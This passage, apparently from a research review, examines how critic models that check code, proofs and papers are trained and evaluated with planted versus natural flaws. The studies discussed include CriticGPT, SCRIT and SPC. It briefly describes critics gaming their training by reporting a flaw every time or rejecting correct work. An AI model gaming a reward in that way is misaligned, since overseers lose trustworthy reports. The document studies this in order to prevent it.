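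Critiques of ordinary code can be hard to compare. If one warns of an obscure conflict between two libraries, a contractor could spend an hour checking the warning, and both critiques may have missed something worse. McAleese and colleagues worried that style would sway people in this position. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious problem, so comparing critiques of them teaches a critic little. With a planted bug, the contractor can check whether each critique caught it, and OpenAI points out that this is easy for the person who planted the bug.

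Contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or had invented a problem. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better overall when the form described a known bug. They often disagreed on ordinary low-rated code from ChatGPT, where the form had no such description. The code was also different, so the description may not explain all of the increase in agreement.

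To find out whether tampering was worth the effort, McAleese and colleagues trained a version of the critic only on critiques of unmodified code. It did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. They suspect that contractors disagreed so often about unmodified code that the reward model learned poorly from their rankings.

This is the best evidence that planted bugs helped CriticGPT, but it is weak. GPT-4 did the scoring instead of people, and the team published no figures. Judging by the token counts, the full training set had about 5,700 unmodified answers and 7,300 tampered ones. If the team left out the tampered answers, this version had fewer than half the examples, which may explain some of its weaker performance.

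### Catching more or inventing less

Every comment in a CriticGPT critique begins by quoting a passage of the code. The search procedure makes the critic start another quotation at the point where it would otherwise have stopped:

- The critic writes four critiques.
- The reward model picks the best two, and the critic extends each of them in four different ways.
- The procedure repeats the second step twice more.

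This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The search returns the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ is a constant that the user of the critic sets. Raising λ favours longer critiques. The four settings that the team tested gave an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages, so a developer can choose how talkative the critic should be without retraining it.

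With reinforcement learning alone, the critic invented fewer problems than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive. The search made them more comprehensive again. The same search, run on ChatGPT with the critic's reward model, also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never reached CriticGPT's precision, so the search cannot replace the training.

McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting is best. Finding out would require collecting a separate set of human ratings at each setting, training a model on each set and comparing the results, which they consider too expensive. They assume instead that raters who catch more bugs will produce better training data, but they acknowledge reason for doubt because a critic may remove some human biases and add consistent biases of its own.

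### Critics and people together

A person can delete problems that a critic model invents. OpenAI tested this with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each answer. Some wrote a critique from scratch, while others edited one written by CriticGPT. Those who edited often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added new ones.

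The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, but they contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems. No search setting gave CriticGPT alone as good a trade-off between comprehensiveness and these faults. On natural bugs, raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's (63%).

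OpenAI also tested CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. Most were not code, and CriticGPT criticised them without the search step. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater reviewed answers rated flawless, without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

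The comparison overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% seems to cover flawless answers in general. If the critic reported a problem in a quarter of the answers, the two methods would have found the same number of bad answers. The critic would still have saved work, since people would have reread only a quarter of the answers. The contractors may also have accepted some wrong complaints. These answers had no planted flaws, so there was no record to check the complaints against, unlike with the misleading summaries in the 2022 study.

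In another experiment, the team sampled many solutions to hard programming-contest problems, then paired a program that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program without running either, and critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues think the effort was unbalanced, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce these programs, while the critic got one attempt at each.

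CriticGPT read only short pieces of code, usually in isolation. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI later found that a reviewer did much better with access to the whole codebase than with only the proposed change.

### Injected errors and self-correction

A program can plant errors far more cheaply than contractors can. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) used errors planted by a program to teach small models to correct themselves. The training mostly failed, even though the planted errors closely matched the models' own.

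The idea comes from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on good driving doesn't learn to recover when it drifts towards the edge of the lane, so engineers artificially shift the camera's position during training and teach the model to steer back. Wu and colleagues did something similar with versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, they chose between one and four correct steps and replaced each with three new ones: a wrong step, the words "Ah! I made a mistake", and the original correct step. They trained the models to write the last two, but not the wrong step. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model only on correct solutions.

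The multiplication errors imitated mistakes that Wu and colleagues had seen such models make. Half of the errors in addition steps were wrong carries, and most of the rest changed one or two digits. To check the resemblance, they collected 100 solutions in which a model had made a mistake, and had the program plant 10,000 errors at the point where each solution went wrong. In at least 95% of cases, the program reproduced the model's exact wrong step at least once. For Qwen, more than 15% of the planted errors were identical to the real one in about 70% of cases.

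Practice on these errors raised accuracy in multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained roughly 10 points and Gemma nothing. To see why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off immediately after a wrong step and had the model continue. They then counted how often it recognised the mistake:

| Model and task | Recognised a planted error | Recognised a natural error |
|---|---|---|
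| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen still noticed most natural errors in multiplication, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the wrong step.

Wu and colleagues concluded that natural errors depend on context in a way that the planted ones did not. They had first suspected that models missed their own multiplication errors because checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it, but the models also missed their own errors in Sudoku, where moves are easy to check. The program planted errors at random places, many at steps the model would have got right. A model's own errors occur where it rates the wrong step as most likely, so whatever causes the mistake probably also keeps the model from detecting it. The model's habit of repeating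 a mistake it has just acknowledged fits this explanation.

The result applies less directly to a critic, because a critic reads someone else's work and doesn't necessarily share the writer's blind spots. But it often will share them, since developers may use the same model to write and to review. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer, for example, are part of the same model.

Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning works better because the model practises on mistakes it has made, though they did not run reinforcement learning themselves. Planted errors can help in reinforcement learning too. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), researchers put mistakes into a conversation and used reinforcement learning to train small models to ignore them. Compared with the same training without planted errors, accuracy was 43% higher when the mistakes were in the model's own earlier replies and 60%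 higher when they were in the user's messages. A model may find it easier to ignore a mistake already in the conversation than to notice one in the middle of its own reasoning, so both results can be right.

### Learning from a model's own wrong answers

The main alternative to planting flaws is to train on natural ones and confirm in some other way that they exist. In mathematics, the known answer can confirm this, because a solution that ends in the wrong answer must contain a mistake. The known answer doesn't show where the mistake is, but a critique that leads to the right answer has probably found it.

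In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) built their training set on this principle. GPT-4 Turbo marked each step of a model's solution as right or wrong, and a model then rewrote the solution from the first step marked wrong. They kept a critique if the rewrite turned a wrong answer into a right one, or if the critique marked no errors in a solution with the right answer. In all other cases, they had the model try again. In a later round, the newly trained critic did the same with its own solutions.

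The test can pass a bad critique, because a model may reach the right answer despite it. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 of the kept critiques of wrong solutions from each of two datasets, and found that 86% and 85% identified the first error and the reason for it. So roughly one critique in seven was a bad example, within the range people found when they checked planted errors by hand.

A Llama model trained this way solved 57.6% of a set of competition problems, up from 50.4%. Letting it criticise and revise its solutions raised this only to 57.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from better first attempts.

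*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SCRIT, a method in which a model writes its own training data. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters criticised other models' solutions while it could see a correct reference solution to the same problem. Without the reference solution, it tended to approve wrong solutions step after step. Tang and colleagues kept a critique only if the model then judged the corrected solution to be free of errors. They removed the reference solutions before training so that the model would learn to criticise without them.

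They also compared this method directly with planting. Using the same problems and solutions, they trained one version on critiques of errors that the model had itself planted in correct solutions. The scores show how often the critic ended with the right answer after criticising a solution, averaged over three sets of solutions:

| Training data | Ended with the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 53.0% |
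| Critiques of planted errors | 49.0% |
| Critiques of models' own solutions, no correct solution in view | 55.1% |
| Critiques of models' own solutions, correct solution in view | 58.3% |

Training on planted errors left the model worse than no training at all. Tang and colleagues found that the planted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips or one variable mistaken for another. This is a weak test of OpenAI's method, because Tang and colleagues prompted the model to plant errors and describe no check that they were hard to find. But it does show that training on carelessly planted errors can make a model worse.

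Training on natural flaws also had weaknesses. *SCRIT* raised the score from 39.7% to 50.0% on solutions chosen because they were wrong, but only from 61.7% to 62.9% on the model's own solutions. The filter also favours easy problems. About 92% of the critiques of school word problems passed it, compared with 27% for olympiad problems, so the critic got the least practice on the hardest mistakes.

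Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, found a similar pattern outside mathematics. They trained a small critic to notice when a model misquotes a table or leaves out part of it. One copy, trained on a model's natural mistakes that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had labelled, had an average F1 score of 78.2, compared with 69.5 for the untrained critic. Another copy, trained on mistakes that a program had planted by simple rules, improved on tables or models like those in its training but got worse on financial tables and on answers from a different kind of model. Yang and colleagues suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the planted data. The comparison somewhat favours the first critic, because Sonnet 3.7 also labelled the test and that critic may have picked up Sonnet's labelling habits.

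Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that *Critic-CoT* needs problems with a checkable answer. An essay about free buses has no such answer, so planted flaws remain useful for essays like it.

### Reinforcement learning since 2025

Tang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both trained their critics to imitate good critiques. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used reinforcement learning, and many of the resulting critics learn from natural errors. The critic in *RefCritic* (2025) earns one reward for correctly judging whether a solution is right, and another when its comments lead a second model to a right answer. Its training data didn't mark which steps were wrong, but its stronger version still scored 77 out of 100 on average on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step.

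*Critique-RL* (2025) splits the training into two stages, the first of which teaches the critic to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In one example, a critic trained by imitation approved a wrong answer, but after reinforcement learning it found the error and suggested a correction that worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the approach to mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), alternating between training the model to check proofs and training it to write them. Because the final answer is a poor test of a proof, DeepSeek also has a model check whether the problems reported in a critique are real.

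Planted errors have worked best in combination with natural ones. In *SPC*, Chen and colleagues first trained their critic by imitation on natural errors that people had labelled, which raised its accuracy on ProcessBench from 62.8% to 70.8%. Reinforcement learning on errors planted by their sneaky generator then added another 7 points. *CECOR* (2026), a system for correcting false factual claims, reverses the order. Its model learns by imitation to repair planted errors, then is trained by reinforcement learning on false claims from fact-checking datasets.

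A model can also plant errors in its own reasoning. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), the model corrupts part of a correct solution it has written, then has to reach the right answer from the corrupted version. As it gets better at recovering, it has to find more damaging corruptions.

### How training goes wrong

If nearly every training text contains a flaw, a critic can score well by reporting a flaw every time. Suppose it gains a point for each correct verdict and loses one for each wrong verdict, and nine texts in ten are flawed. A critic that always reports a flaw averages 0.8 points. A useful critic, which catches 70% of the flaws and raises false alarms on 10% of sound texts, averages 0.44. If half the texts are sound, the useful critic averages 0.6 and the one that always reports a flaw averages 0. Chen and colleagues therefore made half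 of the steps their critic trained on correct.

A balanced mix isn't always enough to keep a critic from rejecting correct work. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of their critic only on GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, without the later round on its own solutions. It flagged 93.7% of the wrong solutions to competition problems and had the highest F1 score of the versions compared. But when it revised its own solutions using its own critiques, its accuracy fell from 53.2% to 41.2% because it kept changing correct answers. After one round of the adversarial game in *SPC*, the critic caught 86% of the bad steps in one benchmark, up from 74%, but accepted only 59% of the good ones, down from 68%. Another round largely restored the balance.

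Training can also make a critic too lenient. On a benchmark of long solutions, two rounds of *SPC* raised the share of good steps the critic accepted from 46% to 68%, but the share of bad steps it caught fell from 64% to 53%. Its average score rose, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop in bad steps caught.

Developers can also train the model that receives critiques to resist false ones. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), a helpful critic points out the error in a wrong solution, and a misleading critic makes a planted false complaint about a correct one. The model that wrote the solution has to decide whether to change it without knowing which critic it faces.

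A critic may learn only the types of flaw that people planted. According to McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tries to limit this problem in a checker for steps of formal logic, using 20,000 errors planted from templates. The templates naturally produced many confusions of "and" with "or", so the paper cuts back the most common types and keeps rarer ones, such as a missing prerequisite or a circular argument. Rebalancing helps only with types that somebody has thought to plant, so it cannot add equivocation if no template includes it.

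Finally, a critic may learn the planter's style. Wu and colleagues tried prompting language models to plant errors and found that the models often pointed out the mistake in the text, which would teach a critic to look for such remarks. Other traces are harder to see. Chen and colleagues took their solutions from several families of models to vary the style, but the sneaky generator rewrote every bad step, while the good steps came unchanged from the original solutions, so a critic could gain points by recognising the generator's phrasing. The critic's better scores on natural errors show that it learned more than that, but there may be no such test for a critic trained on essays. CriticGPT's contractors may also have passed on their own style, because they overrated the critiques they had written and the reward model learned from those rankings.

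## Testing whether scores on planted flaws predict detection of natural ones

Suppose a critic finds 80% of the flaws that researchers planted in a hundred essays. One reader may conclude that it will also find about 80% of the flaws that writers make by accident, a claim about the level of the score. A more cautious reader may conclude only that it will find more of these accidental flaws than a rival that scored 60%, a claim about ranking. If a third critic finds only 10% of the planted flaws, a reader may conclude that it will miss most natural ones too, a claim about failure.

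The ranking claim can be true even if the level claim is false, as when the first two critics find 40% and 30% of natural flaws. If they find 40% and 50%, both claims are false.

### When failure carries over

The claim that critics that fail on planted flaws will also fail on natural ones seems safest, and Dycke and Gurevych rely on it. They concede that the errors they planted in research papers probably differ in distribution from real ones. But they argue that if a reviewer's output does not respond to broken logic under controlled conditions, "it will also fail on real papers", whereas a reviewer that does respond may still do poorly on them.

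Teo and colleagues reason the same way about their planted contradictions. Human raters read 50 of them and judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. A poor fit can only make a contradiction easier for a critic to find, so a critic that scores low on the benchmark should also score low on real mistakes.

The argument also holds only if the planted flaws are no harder for the critic to find than the natural ones. But some methods of planting flaws are designed to make them hard to find. OpenAI's contractors reworked their bugs until a critic missed them at least some of the time, and the *FLAWS* pipeline discarded every error that a copy of the writing model found.

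Suppose half the flaws in a set are easy and half are hard, and a critic finds each easy one 90% of the time and each hard one 10% of the time. Its recall is 50%. Now the researchers run the critic once and discard every flaw it finds. Of 100 flaws, about 5 easy ones and 45 hard ones remain, and on a second run the critic finds about 9 of these 50, or 18%. The filtering lowered its recall even though the critic is the same. Nobody has filtered natural flaws in this way, so the 18% is a poor reason to expect the critic to fail on them.

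Dycke and Gurevych checked that their edits damaged the paper and read plausibly, but did not select them for difficulty, so this objection does not apply to them. A different objection is that their edits break the links between a paper's results, conclusions and findings. A reviewer that misses such a break may still detect that a paper does not compare its method with any other, or that an essay's survey covers only six towns. Missing one kind of planted flaw is evidence that a reviewer will miss natural flaws of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about other kinds.

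Dycke and Gurevych found no significant change in whole reviews, but a reviewer could still have caught a few of the errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested other reviewing systems on 115 papers from the same set, counting an error as found if the review mentioned it among the paper's weaknesses. The best system found 27%, the next 21%, and AgentReview 15%. The best system had noted some of the errors it missed in its working log but left them out of the review. We should expect these systems to miss most, but not all, natural errors of this kind.

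### Estimating how many flaws remain

Software testers have long relied on the level claim. They seed a program with *S* bugs, search it, and find *s* of the seeded bugs and *n* natural ones. If they find both kinds at the same rate, then *s*/*S* is also the share of natural bugs they have found, and the natural total is about

*n* × *S* ÷ *s*

Suppose testers find 16 of 20 seeded bugs, along with 8 natural bugs. If they find natural bugs at the same 80% rate, there are 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 in total, and 2 remain. But if they find only 40% of natural bugs, the total is 20 and 12 remain, six times the estimate.

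Even if the detection rates for planted and natural flaws are equal, 20 planted flaws are too few for a precise estimate. Finding 16 of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 94%, which puts the total number of natural flaws between 8.5 and 14.

The formula also requires somebody to confirm that the *n* natural finds are real, which takes a lot of work when critics make many comments. The top system in Litvak's test made about 441 comments that matched no planted error. Counting them all as natural errors would give an estimate of more than 600 natural errors in ten papers.

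A study of circuit designs provides the data to check the formula. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) showed 12 language models one piece of hardware description code at a time and asked whether it met its specification. For 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with a real bug, and a mutant, which is a copy of the correct version in which a program changed a single operator. The real bugs came from a language model's failed attempts to write the code. In simulation, every buggy version failed a test that the correct one passed.

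Together, the 12 models had 504 chances to catch a real bug and 504 to catch a mutant. They missed 28 real bugs and 9 mutants. Most models could spot both kinds, but ten of the 12 missed more real bugs than mutants. Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to catch because each changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code written to look right.

If we treat the mutants as seeded bugs, the formula gives 476 × 504 ÷ 495, or about 485 real bugs. The true total is 504, so the estimate is only 4% too low. But it implies that reviewers missed about 9 real bugs, when they missed 28. A planted test can therefore give a close estimate of the total number of flaws and still badly underestimate how many remain undetected.

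This is better evidence than most because Mahmud's planted and real bugs appear in the same designs, so differences in topic or length cannot explain the gap. Failed tests identified the real bugs, so the set is not limited to bugs that people had noticed. The main weakness is that the models also rejected about a fifth of the correct versions. A tendency to reject designs whether or not they contain bugs raises detection of both kinds, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

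Mahmud also had to correct labels on the natural bugs. In six pairs from the original 120 designs, the version labeled buggy behaved the same as the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. These six pairs accounted for half of all missed bugs. Without this correction, real bugs would have looked much harder to catch than they are, so anyone who finds a large gap between planted and natural scores should check for mislabeled pairs first.

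### Reweighting by type

Planted flaws may misrepresent natural ones simply because the types occur in different proportions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, whose benchmark uses equal numbers of four types of error, warns that its types may not reflect the errors that occur naturally in papers. A researcher who knows the natural proportions can correct for the difference by weighting the critic's recall on each type, *r*, by the share of natural flaws of that type, *w*. The expected recall on natural flaws is the sum of *w* × *r* over the types.

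A critic that catches 90% of false premises and 40% of missing premises scores 65% on an even mix of the two planted flaws. If 20% of natural flaws are false premises and 80% are missing premises, it should catch 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of them.

The correction fails if a type of natural flaw was never planted. Suppose 30% of natural flaws are shifts in the meaning of a word, and none of these were planted. If the critic catches half of the other 70%, they contribute 35 points to its recall. It may catch none of the shifts or all of them, so its recall on natural flaws could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

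Reweighting the planted scores also fails if natural flaws are subtler than planted ones of the same type. Writers usually leave out a premise because it seems obvious to them, and readers are likely to find it obvious too. If the critic catches only 20% of natural missing premises, its overall recall falls to 34%, and no weighting of the planted scores would have predicted that.

The weights are hard to get right because people can only count the flaws they have found. Suppose 100 natural flaws consist of 20 false premises and 80 missing ones, and a human reader has the same recall as the critic, 90% on false premises and 40% on missing ones. The reader finds 18 false premises and 32 missing ones, a 36/64 mix. Reweighting with those shares predicts a recall of 58%, but the true figure is 50%. Dividing each count by the reader's recall for that type would fix the error, but this requires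 knowing the reader's recall on natural flaws.

The database study by Venkat and Anjali illustrates most of these problems. Their checker decides whether to show, flag or withhold an answer that a language model has drawn from a database. They planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in answers labelled correct. If an error changed the database query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer to match the new results.

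Fixed rules handle four of the kinds: a table that doesn't exist, a bad join between tables, a number that no result contains, and a stand-in code such as −1 treated as a real value. The checker withheld all 240 of these. The other four kinds depend on the judgement of a language model:

| Planted error | Withheld after planting | Same answers withheld before planting | Newly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
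| Wrong time window | 90% | 42% | 32 of 35 |
| Wrong aggregate, such as a sum in place of an average | 75% | 38% | 26 of 37 |
| Changed intent | 75% | 33% | 29 of 40 |
| Partial answer | 70% | 33% | 28 of 40 |

The last column excludes answers that the checker withheld even when they were correct. Planting an error made the checker withhold between 70% and 91% of the remaining answers.

The answering model also made mistakes of its own, in 410 of 1,515 labelled answers. The checker withheld 43.7% of these wrong answers and 35.7% of the correct ones, so it barely distinguished the two. If it would have withheld 35.7% of the wrong answers even without their mistakes, the mistakes caused it to withhold only about 12% of the rest (8 points out of 64.3). This comparison is rough, because questions that the model gets wrong tend to be harder and may trigger the checker for other reasons.

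Reweighting cannot close this gap. The checker withheld at least 70% of every planted kind, so any weighted average of those rates would be at least 70%, not 43.7%. The natural mistakes must include kinds that nobody planted, or subtler versions of the planted ones.

Venkat and Anjali describe one plausible kind. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a chemical, and the query counts the rows whose location column names that state. It returns 2, but the true answer is 213 because the organisation stopped filling in the column years ago. The table exists and the arithmetic is right, so none of the checks catches the error.

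The study also bears on how to rank the checks inside the system. The fixed rules scored perfectly on planted errors, but the answering model rarely made those errors, so the rules contributed almost nothing on its real answers. The best signal was how often the model's results agreed when it was asked the same question five times. Ranking answers by agreement alone put a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the full score. A planted test measures how well a check catches its own kind of error, so ranking checks by that result ignores how often the error occurs.

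### Does the ranking survive?

OpenAI tested CriticGPT both on bugs that contractors had inserted and on natural bugs that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's answers. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs and 63% of the time on the natural ones. The human reviewers did better on the natural bugs, so the difference between these rates is not a clean measure of how well the critic's skill carried over.

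Inserted bugs can rank models differently from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues plotted the share of inserted bugs that each model caught against the share of its critiques that were comprehensive on natural bugs. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT clearly beat ChatGPT on inserted bugs but could be less comprehensive on natural ones, partly because it had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The inserted bugs in the test were also more like its training data than the natural bugs were.

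They also point to two other causes: CriticGPT was more cautious, and it had received less computing power than ChatGPT. When they trained a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of computing power, CriticGPT beat it on both sets of bugs. Adding the search procedure also generally improved models on both sets. So scores on planted bugs ranked similar models correctly but gave the wrong order for a critic trained on planted flaws and a stronger general model, which is the comparison a developer makes when choosing between a specialised critic and a newer general-purpose model.

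Ranking also held for large differences, but not for small ones, in a study of texts closer to essays. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, had a model write balanced answers to questions such as whether abortion should be legal. The model received arguments for both sides from ProCon, a website that collects them, and had to convey all of them and add none. The researchers looked for arguments that the model had made up or left out.

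The researchers planted errors by changing the list of arguments that the model's answer was supposed to cover. Starting with a faithful answer, they added an argument to the list to create a dropped argument, or removed one to create a made-up argument. Since they didn't edit the answer, it carries no trace of the planting.

For natural errors, they annotated the model's own failures and separated clear ones from ambiguous ones. An ambiguous error might drop half an argument, repeat one, attribute one to the wrong side, or turn "consensus" into "unanimity".

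They compared three detectors. One was a language model trained only on faithful answers and planted errors. Another, called salience, traces how strongly each word of the supplied arguments influenced the answer. The simplest measures how many words the arguments and the answer share. The figures below are for dropped arguments and give the chance that a detector rates a random faulty answer as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing would give 50%.

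| Detector | Planted, original wording | Planted, paraphrased | Natural, clear | Natural, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language model | 98.6% | 99.3% | 90.5% | 75.6% |
| Salience | 87.5% | 83.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| Shared words | 89.0% | 74.6% | 79.5% | 83.4% |

The trained model lost some accuracy on clear natural errors but stayed well ahead. Counting shared words was slightly better than salience on planted errors in the original wording but clearly worse on clear natural ones. On ambiguous errors, the crudest method beat the trained model by almost eight points. The trained model's training data had no partial omissions, so this is another case of a critic doing poorly on a type of error that was not planted.

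The results for ambiguous errors are less certain than the others. The category is made up of leftover cases, and annotators agreed on it less often, so some of the drop may reflect doubtful labels. Training on clear natural errors as well as planted ones did not reverse the drop. Detection of clear dropped arguments rose from 90.5% to 95.6%, but detection of ambiguous ones fell from 75.6% to 64.0%. Chang and colleagues also tested only whether an answer was faithful to the arguments supplied, whereas a critic of essays has to judge whether the arguments are good.

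### Errors that authors admitted

For research papers, the best source of natural flaws is the authors, who sometimes publish a correction or withdraw a paper and explain why. Either gives a researcher a text with a mistake that its authors accept.

Such records need a lot of cleaning. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) began with 6,018 withdrawn preprints whose authors had cited a critical error. Many withdrawal comments only mentioned "some mistakes", and language models screened the set down to 2,190. The researchers then excluded more by hand. Some papers gave the same reason, a sign error in equation 1, which seems to have been a template on the preprint server. Others were withdrawn because of a bug in the code or an error in another paper, which no one could have detected from the manuscript.

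Teo and colleagues ran four reviewing systems on papers from this collection and on their planted contradictions. They scored the withdrawn papers in two ways, strictly, requiring a match with the author's comment, and loosely, accepting a similar concern:

| System | Loose match | Strict match |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' own system | 26.1% | 16.1% |
| AgentReview | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| AI Reviewer | 13.7% | 9.0% |
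| LLM-Review | 5.2% | 2.4% |

Teo and colleagues' system was also the best on planted contradictions, where it caught over 70% of those that affected a paper's main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. On withdrawn papers, its lead shrank to 1.4 times under the loose rule and 1.8 times under the strict one. The planted scores therefore correctly predicted which system would do best, but greatly overestimated its lead. The order of the next two systems on withdrawn papers depends on which rule we use, so a planted test could not have predicted it reliably.

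The fall from over 70% to 26% reflects more than the difference between planted and natural errors. The withdrawn papers come mostly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while all four systems were designed for machine-learning papers. Some authors' comments are also too vague to match against the systems' criticisms. In one case, the author blamed a flaw in Lemma 9 and the system questioned the proof of Lemma 9, but the judging model did not count this as an exact match.

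The choice of grader makes results on natural errors hard to compare over time. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of errors that authors or retraction notices had confirmed. The best result reported there was 21%. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested newer models on 29 of SPOT's errors, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55%) when it read each paper once. Google's tool, which uses the same model but checks the parts of each paper separately, found 26 (90%).

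Part of that progress comes from a change in grading. The original grader required key terms to match, while Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description and had a person check each grade. The sample is also small. The true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 72% for the single reading and 74% to 96% for the tool, so the tool's advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

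Published retractions pose another problem because a system with a search engine may read about the error instead of finding it. Teo and colleagues turned off their literature search on withdrawn papers for this reason. Google's tool uses web search in its last stage to check for invented references, which could have raised its score in this way. Nobody has written about a planted error, so it avoids the problem unless the critic finds the original paper and compares the two versions.

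Critics do not always score lower on natural errors than on planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42 of Litvak's 100 planted errors and 55% of the natural errors in SPOT. We cannot tell from this which kind is harder, because the planted errors were in psychology papers, the natural ones were in proofs, and the grading rules differed. A gap in either direction between two separate benchmarks is weak evidence about the effect of planting. Studies that test the same critics on both kinds of error are more useful, and Mahmud's is the most useful of these because it also matched the texts.

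A benchmark of natural flaws can rank critics that an easier test cannot separate. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of checking proofs with a language model. One reads the whole proof at once, and the other first rewrites it as self-contained blocks, each with its premises and conclusion, and checks them one by one. On competition proofs written by models, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps. On 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, the block method found clearly more. A test of short texts with obvious planted errors would probably also fail to show which critic is better, because all of them would score near the top.

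Like arguments with planted flaws, the corrected papers may contain errors that nobody has recorded, since authors disclose only the errors they know about. A complaint that matches no disclosed error may therefore still be right, so Barkallah and colleagues treat the number of unmatched complaints as an upper limit on false alarms. In the competition proofs, people labelled every step, so an unmatched complaint is wrong.

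Recall on retracted papers can be almost meaningless without a count of false alarms, because a model that flags nearly every paper would appear to catch almost every retracted one. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes an experiment in which three language models judged whether published articles from eight journals contained clear errors. Gemma 3 27B flagged nearly all of the articles, and GPT-OSS 120B flagged over 90% in six of the journals.

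Experts can measure a critic's precision on natural flaws by judging its complaints. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a model to look for mistakes in published machine-learning papers and asked experts to verify 316 of its findings. The experts confirmed 83.2%. This method cannot measure recall, because the sample leaves out any mistakes the model missed.

### Validating a planted test

A developer can learn how far to trust a planted test by running several critics once on both planted and natural flaws. The natural sample can be much smaller than the planted one, but it has to be the right kind.

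1. Draw the natural texts at random from the kind that the critic will review. Texts that became known for their errors contain errors that somebody could notice, as OpenAI's natural bugs did.
2. Plant flaws in copies of the same texts. As in Mahmud's matched designs, subject, length and style then cannot explain a difference in scores.
3. Have two experts list the natural flaws independently, before they see what any critic wrote.
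4. Collect the critics' other complaints, hide which critic made each one, and have the experts judge them. Keep the flaws confirmed at this stage on a separate list, because a list made from critics' findings makes critics look good.
5. Check the labels again. Remove flaws that no reader could detect from the text, and have a second person reassess a sample.
6. Fix the scoring rule and the predictions before running the critics.

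The experts will miss some natural flaws, and the seeding formula gives a rough estimate of how many. If one expert finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, then treating the first expert's 12 as the seeds gives an estimated total of 10 × 12 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they found 16, so they missed about 4. People tend to overlook the same things, so 20 is probably too low.

The relabelling in the fifth step can change the results a lot. When Venkat and Anjali relabelled a set of database answers with a rebuilt version of their labelling model, the old and new labels agreed on 90.8% of the answers kept both times. But 114 answers changed from wrong to right and only 18 from right to wrong, and the answering model's measured accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.6%.

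The number of natural flaws a researcher needs depends on the claim. Measuring a recall of around 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 flaws, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 400. Venkat and Anjali set 100 wrong answers as their minimum for a second benchmark, got 73, and warned that their intervals were wide. Flaws in the same text are not independent, so the researcher should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole texts, much as Venkat and Anjali resampled whole databases.

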